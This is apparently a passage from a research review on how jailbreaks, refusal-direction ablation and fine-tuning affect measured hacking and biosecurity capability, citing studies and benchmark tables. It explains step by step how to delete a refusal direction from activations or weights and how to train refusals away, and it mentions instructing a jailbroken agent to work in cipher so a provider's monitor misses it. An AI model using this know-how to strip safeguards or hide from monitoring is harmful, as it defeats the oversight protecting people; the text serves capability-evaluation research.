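Across eight types of jailbreak, the share of accuracy lost ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one of the worst cases, having a second model repeatedly rewrite the prompt reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the grade-school problems by 91%, which would mean a drop from about 94% of problems solved to about 8%. Showing the model many examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, but it worked less than 20% of the time on the biosecurity questions. How often a jailbreak worked was only weakly related to how much it reduced accuracy. Some jailbreaks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, while its accuracy fell by up to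 26%.

When Nikolić and colleagues removed the refusals with further fine-tuning, the models recovered nearly all of their accuracy, so the refusal training did not cause the loss.

Souly and colleagues had rated repeated rewriting among the most effective jailbreaks, but they had chosen requests that were simple to answer, and their grader looked for specific and convincing text. A math problem has one right answer, and a small change to the question can make the model's answer wrong. Writing an exploit is probably more like solving a math problem in this respect.

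Andriushchenko and colleagues found almost no loss of ability in jailbroken agents. They wrote 110 malicious tasks, expanded them to 440 with variants, and made a harmless version of each for comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the malicious tasks without a jailbreak and 16.7% with one. On the tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken agent scored 81.9%, against 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o lost a little more, scoring 84.2% against 89.9%. However, the tasks were easy, each needing two to eight simulated tools, and only one of the 11 categories was cybercrime. A test this easy could miss a loss of ability that would matter in a long attack.

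The jailbreak tax is smaller in stronger models. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them ciphers, to Claude models answering harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with thinking set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the jailbroken figures averaged over the 28 jailbreaks.

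| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Gene cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |

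Most of Opus's average loss comes from the gene cloning test, without which it would be about 3.5%. One of the least damaging jailbreaks uses an automated search for text that gets past Anthropic's filters. It reduced Opus's performance by only 2%, probably because it doesn't change the question.

Nikolić and colleagues had found that the jailbreak tax was about as large for larger Llama models as for smaller ones. The two studies' results may differ because they used different jailbreaks. A stronger model can decode some ciphers that a weaker one can't. But when a jailbreak uses a second model to rewrite the prompt, a careless rewrite can remove details that no model can recover. Zhu and colleagues used no jailbreaks of that kind.

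The 7.7% figure shouldn't be applied to hacking. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues also ran a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score across nine jailbreaks, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Because the model was helpful-only, refusals presumably didn't cause the losses. For the cipher jailbreaks, the researchers told the agent to work in cipher throughout, because a provider's monitor would notice plain text, but it did so only part of the time. An evaluator who has arranged for the filters to be off doesn't need such elaborate jailbreaks and might see a much smaller loss.

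None of these studies reports a jailbreak tax for a serious hacking test. Nikolić and colleagues point out that developers could make this measurement possible by giving researchers access to models without refusals. A researcher could then run such a model on a set of exploit tasks with and without the jailbreak, and the difference in performance would be the tax.

### Why the scores are unstable

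Even a jailbreak that doesn't reduce the model's performance gives a score that is hard to reproduce, because the developer can quickly change the safeguards. In AISI's safeguard test of GPT-5.5, expert testers found a universal jailbreak that drew out prohibited material on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent sessions, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version was effective. An evaluator partway through a series of hacking tests with that jailbreak might have had to switch to another after the update.

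That result also reflects the model's safeguards, not its skill. In AISI's separate tests of skill, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level short tasks. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks accounts for this difference. If a jailbreak produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, it gets a lower rating for the capability it gives an attacker.

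The same jailbreak also works better on some models than on others. In tests by Souly and colleagues, machine-generated strings that worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo had little effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. If an evaluator uses one jailbreak on two models, a gap between their scores may reflect how well each developer trained against it. Using a different jailbreak for each model avoids this problem, but the jailbreaks may then reduce the models' performance by different amounts.

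Results also vary between attempts. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran each task five times and kept the best result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 65.1% to 79.7% and Mistral Large 2's from 67.4% to 90.8%. Mistral hardly ever refused, so most of its gain must have come from extra chances to do the task well. Choosing among jailbreaks has a similar effect. No single jailbreak scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT for any of the three models, but picking the best of the 37 for each request gave scores between 0.95 and 0.99. On a hacking test, trying 37 jailbreaks would also give the model 37 attempts at the problem.

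A jailbroken agent can accept the opening request and still refuse later, which wastes the steps it has already taken. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked every message for refusals because some came only after the agent had used several tools. Over a long session, the jailbreak becomes a smaller part of the model's context, while the commands and their output look increasingly like an attack.

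An evaluator learns nothing about a model's skill from a jailbreak that fails completely, but can learn something from one that partly works. Suppose a jailbroken model solves 20 of 100 tasks, refuses 50 and fails the other 30. The same results without a jailbreak would put its competence between 20% and 70%. With the jailbreak, the 20% is still evidence of what the model can do, but its competence could be above 70%, because the jailbreak itself may have caused some of the 30 failures.

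## Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations or weights

Someone who holds a model's weights can delete its refusal direction without changing the prompt, so the agent receives the hacking task exactly as the test's designers wrote it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) deleted just one direction from the activations of each of 13 open-weight chat models, which then complied with many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The method requires no further training or examples of harmful answers, and the computing cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

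### Finding and deleting the direction

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, which it adds to the list. The running total at any point is the token's activation. This activation is a vector, so like an arrow, it has a length and a direction. Many concepts, such as a text's sentiment or language, seem to have their own directions. The further an activation extends along one of them, the more strongly the model represents that concept.

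Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction by running each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, and the difference, r, points from typical harmless requests toward typical refused ones. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

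Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the activations averaged (1, 5, 6) on the harmful requests and (1, 2, 2) on the harmless ones. Then r is (0, 3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0, 0.6, 0.8).

Ablation subtracts from each activation h the part that lies along r̂:

h' = h − (r̂ᵀh)r̂

The term r̂ᵀh means multiplying the matching entries of r̂ and h and adding up the results. It measures how far h extends along the refusal direction. If h is (2, 1, 3), this comes to 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, so

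h' = (2, 1, 3) − 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, −0.8, 0.6)

The first number stays the same because the refusal direction has a 0 in that position. The new activation has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

Ablation has a side effect even in this small example. The average harmless request has a component of 2.8 along r̂, and the average harmful one has 7.8. The component of h is 3, so it looks like a harmless request, which the model would probably have accepted anyway. Ablation still changes h, because it sets the component to zero rather than to the normal level for harmless requests. The second number in h goes from 1 to −0.8, which could cause errors in a later layer that relies on it.

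Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at every layer and at several positions at the end of the prompt, then kept the one that worked best on separate requests. They deleted it at every layer and for every token. When they instead added r to the activations for harmless requests, the models began to refuse these as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. These refusals show that the direction can cause refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

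It is less clear what the direction represents. The researchers found r̂ by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and they acknowledge that it may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

An evaluator can also make the deletion permanent. An activation is the sum of everything the model's components have added to it, and each component produces its contribution by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, W. The evaluator replaces the matrix with

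W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The output of W' has no component along r̂, because r̂ᵀW' = r̂ᵀW − r̂ᵀW = 0. Making the same change to every matrix that adds to the running total, and to any constants the components add, keeps the refusal direction out of the total. The edited model then behaves as it would if the direction were deleted from its activations while it ran, and it works in a scaffold like any other model.

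### Why ablation can weaken other abilities

Ablation removes everything that lies along r̂, whatever its purpose. Suppose the model represents some useful idea, such as "this input is longer than the memory set aside for it", along a direction f̂ of length 1. The overlap between the two directions is their cosine, ρ = r̂ᵀf̂, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Ablation turns f̂ into f̂ − ρr̂. A later layer that looks for the idea along f̂ now finds

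f̂ᵀ(f̂ − ρr̂) = 1 − ρ²

of its original strength. At ρ = 0.6, that is 64%. The loss shrinks quickly as the overlap falls, to 9% at 0.3 and 1% at 0.1. The sign of ρ makes no difference.

This is a loss of signal, which need not lower the test score by the same amount. A model may still get the right answer from a signal 36% weaker, while even a 5% loss could change the answer when the decision is close. Deleting the same direction again at a later layer removes nothing more unless the model has rebuilt the signal along it in between. Deleting several directions does remove more. If they are perpendicular to one another, the fraction of the useful feature's signal that remains is 1 minus the sum of its squared cosines with them, so deleting three directions with a cosine of 0.3 each would remove 27%.

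### Whether security knowledge overlaps with refusal

There is some reason to expect an overlap, because the harmful requests behind r are about subjects such as hacking, weapons and fraud, while the harmless ones are mostly everyday tasks. The difference between their average activations therefore reflects subject matter as well as refusal. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, warn that every example steers the direction toward the subjects it mentions.

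Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, measured how much the refusal direction overlaps with directions for some general skills in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Its cosine was about −0.22 with the logic direction and about 0.18 with the coding direction. Both are much larger in magnitude than the 0.016 or so typical of two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But by the formula above, removing the refusal direction would cause only a small loss, leaving the logic feature with 95% of its strength and the coding feature with 97%. These estimates are rough because Cristofano derived each skill's direction from only 20 to 30 prompts. Coding in general also isn't the same as building exploits.

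Cristofano nevertheless attributes much of the damage from ordinary ablation to such overlaps. After ablation, the same model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 7.27 to 8.83. Perplexity barely changed in another small model, Ministral 3B. The study reports math and coding results only for the original models and for versions that Cristofano edited with a modified method, so these results don't show whether ordinary ablation harmed those skills.

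Some abilities seem to overlap very little with refusal. An agent has to notice when its approach to a problem can't work, and models do something similar when they recognize that a question has no answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.087 between the direction for this recognition and the safety-refusal direction across 11 models. Removing the refusal direction would weaken a feature with that much overlap by less than 1%.

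The closest evidence on security comes from Hadetskyi and colleagues, who computed a separate refusal direction for each of several subjects in five models. The cybersecurity direction was the most distinct, with cosines of 0.56 to 0.70 with the others, while the directions for illegal goods and violence were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.94. But they appear to have subtracted the same average activation for harmless prompts for every subject, so the cybersecurity direction may be distinct partly because it represents the subject as well as refusal. Deleting it might then remove some of the model's knowledge of cybersecurity along with its refusals. Their measurements can't separate the subject from the refusal. That would require measuring the cosine between refusal and specific security concepts, or testing the edited model on security work that the original doesn't refuse.

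### More than one direction

These cosines are also evidence against the idea that a model has a single refusal direction. If an evaluator deletes a general refusal direction whose cosine with the cybersecurity direction is 0.6, then by the formula the cybersecurity direction keeps 64% of its strength.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied refusal directions across 11 categories of refusal. Some categories covered harmful requests, and others covered requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated it as a person. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each category had its own direction. The cosine similarities between these directions, shown for Gemma 2 9B, were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

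When the researchers deleted the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. These remaining refusals could easily affect a hacking agent. With its safety refusals gone, the agent may still decline a task by replying that it has no access to other computers, even though the scaffold has given it a command line.

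A direction that Joad and colleagues computed from a mixture of all 11 categories worked far better overall. In one test it reversed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, while the safety direction alone reversed at most 14%. The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with their other test, in which safety refusals nearly disappeared. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference.

The single-direction picture is still partly right. Adding any one of the 11 directions to a model's activations made it refuse about as often as adding any other. The refusals differed mostly in style, from moral objections to terse confusion. The researchers also examined finer-grained features inside two of the models and found a core that all the categories shared and a long tail of specialized ones. Adding one direction can therefore cause every sort of refusal even if removing it doesn't eliminate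 them all.

Hadetskyi and colleagues tried ablation on 24 open-weight models ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. Editing a few middle layers had been enough in some earlier models, but it didn't work across this wider set. The refusal signal was spread over many layers, especially in trillion-parameter models that divide their work among hundreds of specialized subnetworks. Size alone didn't predict how well ablation worked. The same procedure cut refusals by up to 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, by 1.4 in the larger Qwen3-14B, and by 22.8 in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The developer's approach to safety training was a better predictor.

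### Losses on general benchmarks

Ablation usually has little effect on average scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. Arditi and colleagues compared the largest model in each of five families before and after ablation. Changes in score ranged from −1.4 to +0.1 points on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and from −0.7 to +1.5 points on GSM8K, which has grade-school math problems.

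The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. All five models scored lower on it, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The models may have become less likely to contradict false claims, rather than lost knowledge. Still, the drop suggests that ablation does more harm to performance on topics close to those that models refuse, and hacking is one of those they refuse.

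Hadetskyi and colleagues also used MMLU. Among their 24 models, DeepSeek-V3 had the largest loss, at 2.8 percentage points, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.6 points. These results are weak evidence that removing refusals does little damage, because many of the models kept most of their refusals. The researchers edited less than a third of each model's layers, and refusals of cybercrime requests fell by only 15.5 points on average. In Mistral Large, refusals didn't fall at all, so its steady MMLU score doesn't show how removing them would affect the model.

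How much capability a model loses also depends on how the edit is done. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four ablation tools on 16 models to see which models each tool could process. It measured losses against the original for three of the models and three of the tools. Of those three tools, one searches automatically for a good edit and the other two make a single pass. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

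| Model | Original | Search-based tool | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Average change | | −7.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The search-based tool lowered Yi-1.5's score by almost 19 points and barely lowered Mistral's. The first single-pass tool's average change of −0.1 combines two losses of about a point and a gain of 1.5, all small enough to be chance. Each figure comes from a single run. Young reports the share of remaining refusals only for the search-based tool, so the other two may have lowered scores less partly because they removed fewer refusals.

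The search-based edit that badly damaged Yi-1.5's math ability lowered its MMLU score by only 1.6 points. An evaluator who checked only MMLU would have thought the model nearly intact. This weakens the evidence from the 24 models, because MMLU was the only test of their capability.

A later and larger comparison, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), also found small average losses in capability, with some large exceptions. Young tested 42 edited models, most of them edited by deleting refusal directions, on five benchmarks of knowledge, math, coding and following instructions. The average change per model ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points, but some models lost more than 8 points on one coding test. In a separate experiment, a more thorough version of the edit reduced Gemma 4 31B's refusals by a further 19.9 points, but left the model 21.4 points below the original on average and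 53 points below it on another coding test. Losses this large aren't inevitable, since some edited models published by other people refused very little and had lost less than a point on average.

### Damage that short tests can miss

A hacking agent may issue hundreds of commands in a row, and few general benchmarks resemble that. Small losses of competence build up over a long run, just as rare refusals do. If any mistake ends the run, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time rather than 99% will complete 50 steps in 36% of runs rather than 61%. Real agents can notice and fix many of their mistakes, so the gap would usually be smaller. But a one-point difference can easily go undetected on a benchmark. In Young's 2025 comparison, for example, the standard error on GSM8K was about 1.3 points.

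Multiple-choice tests are especially likely to miss changes in a model's predictions. If a model's confidence in the right option falls from 70% to 45% but that option still ranks first, the score doesn't change. Cristofano calls accuracy a blunt instrument for this reason. An agent has less room for error because it has to write a command with the right syntax, remember what it learned forty steps earlier and keep to the format its scaffold expects. Young lists instruction following, coherence over long texts and drift over many turns among the things the 2025 benchmarks may not capture.

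Many ablation tools check for side effects by comparing the original and edited models' predictions for the first token of a reply. In Young's 2026 study, this measure had almost no correlation with the loss of capability, and the difference over whole answers predicted it better. Some of the damage evidently appears only later in an answer, and the answers in that study were far shorter than an agent's run.

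A better check would use the same scaffold and budget as the hacking test, but on long, harmless tasks that the original model doesn't refuse, such as finding and fixing bugs in a large program.

### When some refusals survive

The edit can also leave some refusals in place. In Cristofano's tests, ordinary ablation eliminated refusals in three small models but left 12% in Ministral 14B and 42% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Newer models differ in how often they still refuse after ablation, and Young's 2026 study found no uniform trend toward greater resistance.

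How easily ablation removes a model's refusals depends partly on how the model learned to refuse. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in their safety training. Versions trained with a single safety measure, such as teaching refusals alone, lost their refusals easily. The most resistant version was also pretrained on data that its developers had filtered, reworded and tagged for safety. It still refused most harmful requests after ablation, perhaps because this training had spread the safety signal over many features. The result also depends on the ablation procedure. Qwen3 kept all its refusals in this study, but Hadetskyi and colleagues removed many from one Qwen3 model and hardly any from another. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model's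 refusals are hard to remove.

Any refusals that remain after ablation still lower the model's score, which is the problem ablation was supposed to solve. In the earlier example, the model could solve 40% of tasks but refused 25% of them. If ablation reduces its refusals to 10% and its competence to 38%, the edited model scores 0.90 × 0.38, or about 34%. An evaluator who assumes that the refusals are gone will attribute the whole six-point shortfall to a lack of skill or to damage from the edit, although refusals account for about four of those points. If two equally skilled models are compared, the one that still refuses more often after ablation will appear to be worse at hacking.

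The remaining refusals may also be concentrated on particular tasks. When Hadetskyi and colleagues edited Kimi K2 to stop it refusing cybersecurity requests, its refusal rate fell from 100% to 7% on their own test prompts, but only from 88% to 51% on cybercrime requests from public benchmarks. They noticed that the edited model complied less the more a request differed from the examples they had used to find the direction. So a low refusal rate on short questions about hacking may not hold for an agent that is many steps into building an exploit.

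The system prompt can also greatly affect how often an edited model refuses. In the study by Arditi and colleagues, the edited Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful test requests without its developer's default system prompt, but only 4.4% with it. A scaffold has its own system prompt, so the evaluator needs to count refusals again in the hacking runs.

Counting refusals is harder in an edited model because it often still adds a disclaimer before answering anyway. In Young's 2025 comparison, a search for stock phrases classed 27.8% of 900 answers from edited models as refusals, while a trained classifier classed only 4.3% that way. Across the 42 edited models in the 2026 study, phrase counts from the start of each answer differed from an AI judge's verdicts by an average of 7 points per model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Nobody had checked the judge against human readers on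 edited models, so an evaluator would still have to read some transcripts.

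## Fine-tuning away refusals and fine-tuning for hacking skill

Someone who has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on finding a refusal direction, so it may work on models that still refuse after ablation. But the resulting scores are harder to interpret, because training that stops a model from refusing hacking tasks can also make it better at them.

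### Two ways to train a model to comply

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects requests that the model would refuse and pairs each with an answer that complies. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the compliant answer more likely. For a request x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it reduces

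loss = −ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

where p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability of the second token given the request and the first token. Suppose the model nearly always refuses, so that the first word of the compliant answer has a probability of only 1%. That word adds 4.6 to the loss. Once training has raised its probability to 90%, it adds about 0.1.

If trained refusals mainly affect the first few words of a reply, as some work that David and Gervais cite suggests, fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of compliant answers could be enough to undo them. But the model imitates everything about the examples, so if those answers are vague or wrong, its own may get worse too, even on harmless questions.

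Reinforcement learning doesn't need answers written in advance. The model writes several answers to each request, a grader (often another AI model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A helpful-only reward gives high scores to answers that do what the user asked and no credit to refusals. Because the model learns from its own answers, it is less likely to pick up someone else's style or mistakes.

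This works only if the model complies occasionally, since a request it always refuses gives the grader nothing to reward. If the model complies 1% of the time and writes 16 answers to each request, about 15% of requests will get at least one compliant answer. Rewarding those answers makes compliance more common, so the next round produces more compliant answers to reward.

Some developers try to make their models resist this kind of training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defenses weaken as training continues.

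### Hidden ability or new skill

Capability fine-tuning uses the same two techniques to teach hacking itself. The model either learns from examples of solved security challenges or is rewarded for capturing the flag. Some researchers train small add-ons called adapters on security tasks instead of changing all the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training a model to perform better at harmful tasks separately from undoing its safety training, but one training run can do both.

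The model in the earlier example could solve 40% of tasks but refuses a quarter of them, so it scores 30%. After training on hacking challenges, it scores 48%. If the training removed all its refusals, its competence is 48%, and 10 of the 18 extra points come from ability it already had. If the training left its refusals unchanged, its competence must have risen to 64%, since 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.48, and all 18 points come from new skill.

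If refusals are unrelated to difficulty, the change in the score splits into two parts:

new score − old score = (a′ − a) × c + a′ × (c′ − c)

Here a is the share of tasks the model attempts and c is its competence, while a′ and c′ are the same quantities after training. The first term is the gain from fewer refusals, and the second is the gain from greater skill. To separate them, an evaluator can train another version of the model only to comply, using examples with no hacking in them. If that version attempts every task and scores 40%, the remaining 8 points come from the capability training, assuming the compliance training did not damage the model.

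Even those 8 points may not all reflect new knowledge of hacking. The original model might have known how to build an exploit but run out of time or submitted its answer in the wrong format, and the training might have fixed only that. Whether this counts as teaching a skill or bringing out one the model already had is partly a matter of definition. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights may not care, because an attacker could use the improved model either way. The distinction matters more when someone uses a higher score as evidence that the original model was hiding something.

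OpenAI's security models combine the two kinds of training to different degrees. In May 2026, the company gave vetted defenders a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company had primarily trained it to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. By June, OpenAI was describing an updated version as both "more permissive and more capable", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

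That full version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, where agents must turn known flaws into working exploits, it scored 39.5% against 25.95%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. These gains could come from fewer refusals, more skill or both. Scores for the preview on the same tests would help separate the two effects.

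The next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also had both kinds of training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from, completed 1.5%. Removing Sol's system-level filters raised that to only 2.0%, so the obstacle was almost entirely Sol's own training.

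Yet Sol, with the filters removed, did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, so it can't have refused most of those tasks. Like GLM-5.2, it seems to respond differently to a blunt request for an attack than to a test task that involves building an exploit. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and at finding unknown flaws, but worse on a test that included writing vulnerability reports. OpenAI believes this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Specialized training can remove refusals and raise some hacking scores while lowering others.

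### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In July 2025, researchers at the AI safety organization FAR.AI published software that removes a model's refusals and compares the modified model with the original. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) applied the software to two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

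They fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests, on subjects such as market manipulation and weapons, paired with compliant answers. Most of the published example answers are just an agreement to help and a request for more details. This training is unlikely to teach a model much about hacking. In separate runs, they trained the models on 50 or 1,000 examples of safe answers to see whether someone could remove refusals by accident. They also made versions with refusal ablation.

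The measure they used, "effective dangerous capabilities", resembles the product of willingness and competence used earlier:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the multiple-choice WMDP benchmark. The toolkit takes whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability, so even a model that would otherwise refuse gets a score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers used one AI model to write these requests and another to discard the harmless ones, which left 516 on cyberattacks, 283 on biological weapons and 312 on chemical weapons. The safety gap is the difference between accuracy multiplied by compliance before and after removing refusals.

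In the main biology results, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions with their refusals removed complied with as many as 95%. Their scores on the knowledge test hardly changed. The cyber results, from the study's appendix, look similar for Llama but less so for Qwen. All figures in the table are percentages, and "fine-tuned" means trained on the 51 harmful examples.

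| Model | Compliance: original | Compliance: fine-tuned | Compliance: ablated | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: fine-tuned | Accuracy: ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 60 | 71 | 36 | 35 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 80 | 98 | 46 | 44 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 82 | 100 | 57 | 56 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 87 | not available | 62 | 62 | not available |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 73 | 64 | not available | 34 | 33 | not available |
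| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 | 99 | 100 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21 | 94 | 99 | 63 | 62 | 64 |

Fine-tuning raises the product from about 3% (0.62 × 0.05) to about 54% (0.62 × 0.87) for Llama 405B, and from about 1% to 21% for the smallest Llama model. The increase grows with model size because the larger models have more knowledge, and their original versions refuse nearly everything.

The original Qwen models already complied with at least a fifth of the cyber requests, so fine-tuning had less refusal to remove. The smallest one complied with 73% and became slightly less compliant after fine-tuning. Ablation failed on that model, and the researchers couldn't produce a good ablated version of Llama 405B. Where both methods worked, ablation produced more compliance than fine-tuning.

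Ablation also did less damage to the models' answers. Dombrowski and colleagues asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality score by 10 to 30 percentage points, while ablation left it about the same. Llama 8B's score fell from 93% to 70% after training on the harmful examples, but only to 92% after ablation. The largest model's score fell 5 points after fine-tuning.

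Harmful examples can't be the whole cause, because training on safe answers also lowered Llama 8B's score, to 81% or 83%. The multiple-choice test showed almost none of this damage. The loss of answer quality may therefore be the better warning for a hacking test, although answering trivia is very different from hacking.

Training on the safe examples also removed refusals, even though many of those examples were refusals of harmful requests. After training on 1,000 safe examples, Llama 8B complied with 84% of the cyber requests, up from 1%. This makes capability fine-tuning even harder to interpret, because someone who trains a model only to hack may remove its refusals without meaning to. The same training lowered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy on the cyber questions by 9 points, so not every kind of fine-tuning preserved the models' knowledge.

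### Multiplying scores from different questions

The product of accuracy and compliance is a rough measure because the two numbers come from different questions. If a model complies with 50% of requests and knows the answers to 60% of questions, the product is 30%. Even if both figures came from the same questions, the share that the model both agreed to answer and got right could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how many of the questions it agreed to answer were ones it knew.

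Even those limits don't hold when one set of questions tests knowledge and another tests compliance. The WMDP questions are mostly harmless and multiple-choice, with four options, while the compliance questions are openly malicious and open-ended. A model that can pick the right fact about a network protocol may be unable to explain how to carry out an attack. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would then overestimate the danger. They know of no public benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

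Guessing also inflates the product. A model that never refused and guessed every answer would get about 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, which would give it an effective dangerous capability of about 25%. The ablated version of the smallest Llama model scores about 26% (0.36 × 0.71). The toolkit therefore gives good evidence that refusals hide knowledge the larger models still have, but the product is a weak measure of how well a model could hack.

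### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss along with a study of what an attacker could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and it includes training the model not to refuse and training it to be more capable.

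The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialized training data, and a computing budget of $1 million to $10 million. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match in 2025.

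They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate on them to nearly 0%. With some tuning, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Unlike the supervised fine-tuning in the toolkit study, this training did little apparent harm to the model's abilities, perhaps because the model was learning from its own answers. The two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is loose.

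Wallace and colleagues taught the model to hack by training it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, including high-school and college ones. The model worked in a terminal with security tools and could browse the web, except for sites with solutions. The researchers used Cybench to decide when to stop training and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also ran the model on five small cyber ranges, four rated easy and one medium.

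The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but its score was within the original's error bars. Without hints, it and every other model in the comparison scored 0% on the cyber ranges. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level for cybersecurity. Since o3 had refused only 0.7% of the time, the researchers used the ordinary version rather than a helpful-only one.

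They also tried to raise the scores by training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a predecessor of o3, and by having it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also just try again and again. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solved at least once in k tries:

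share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

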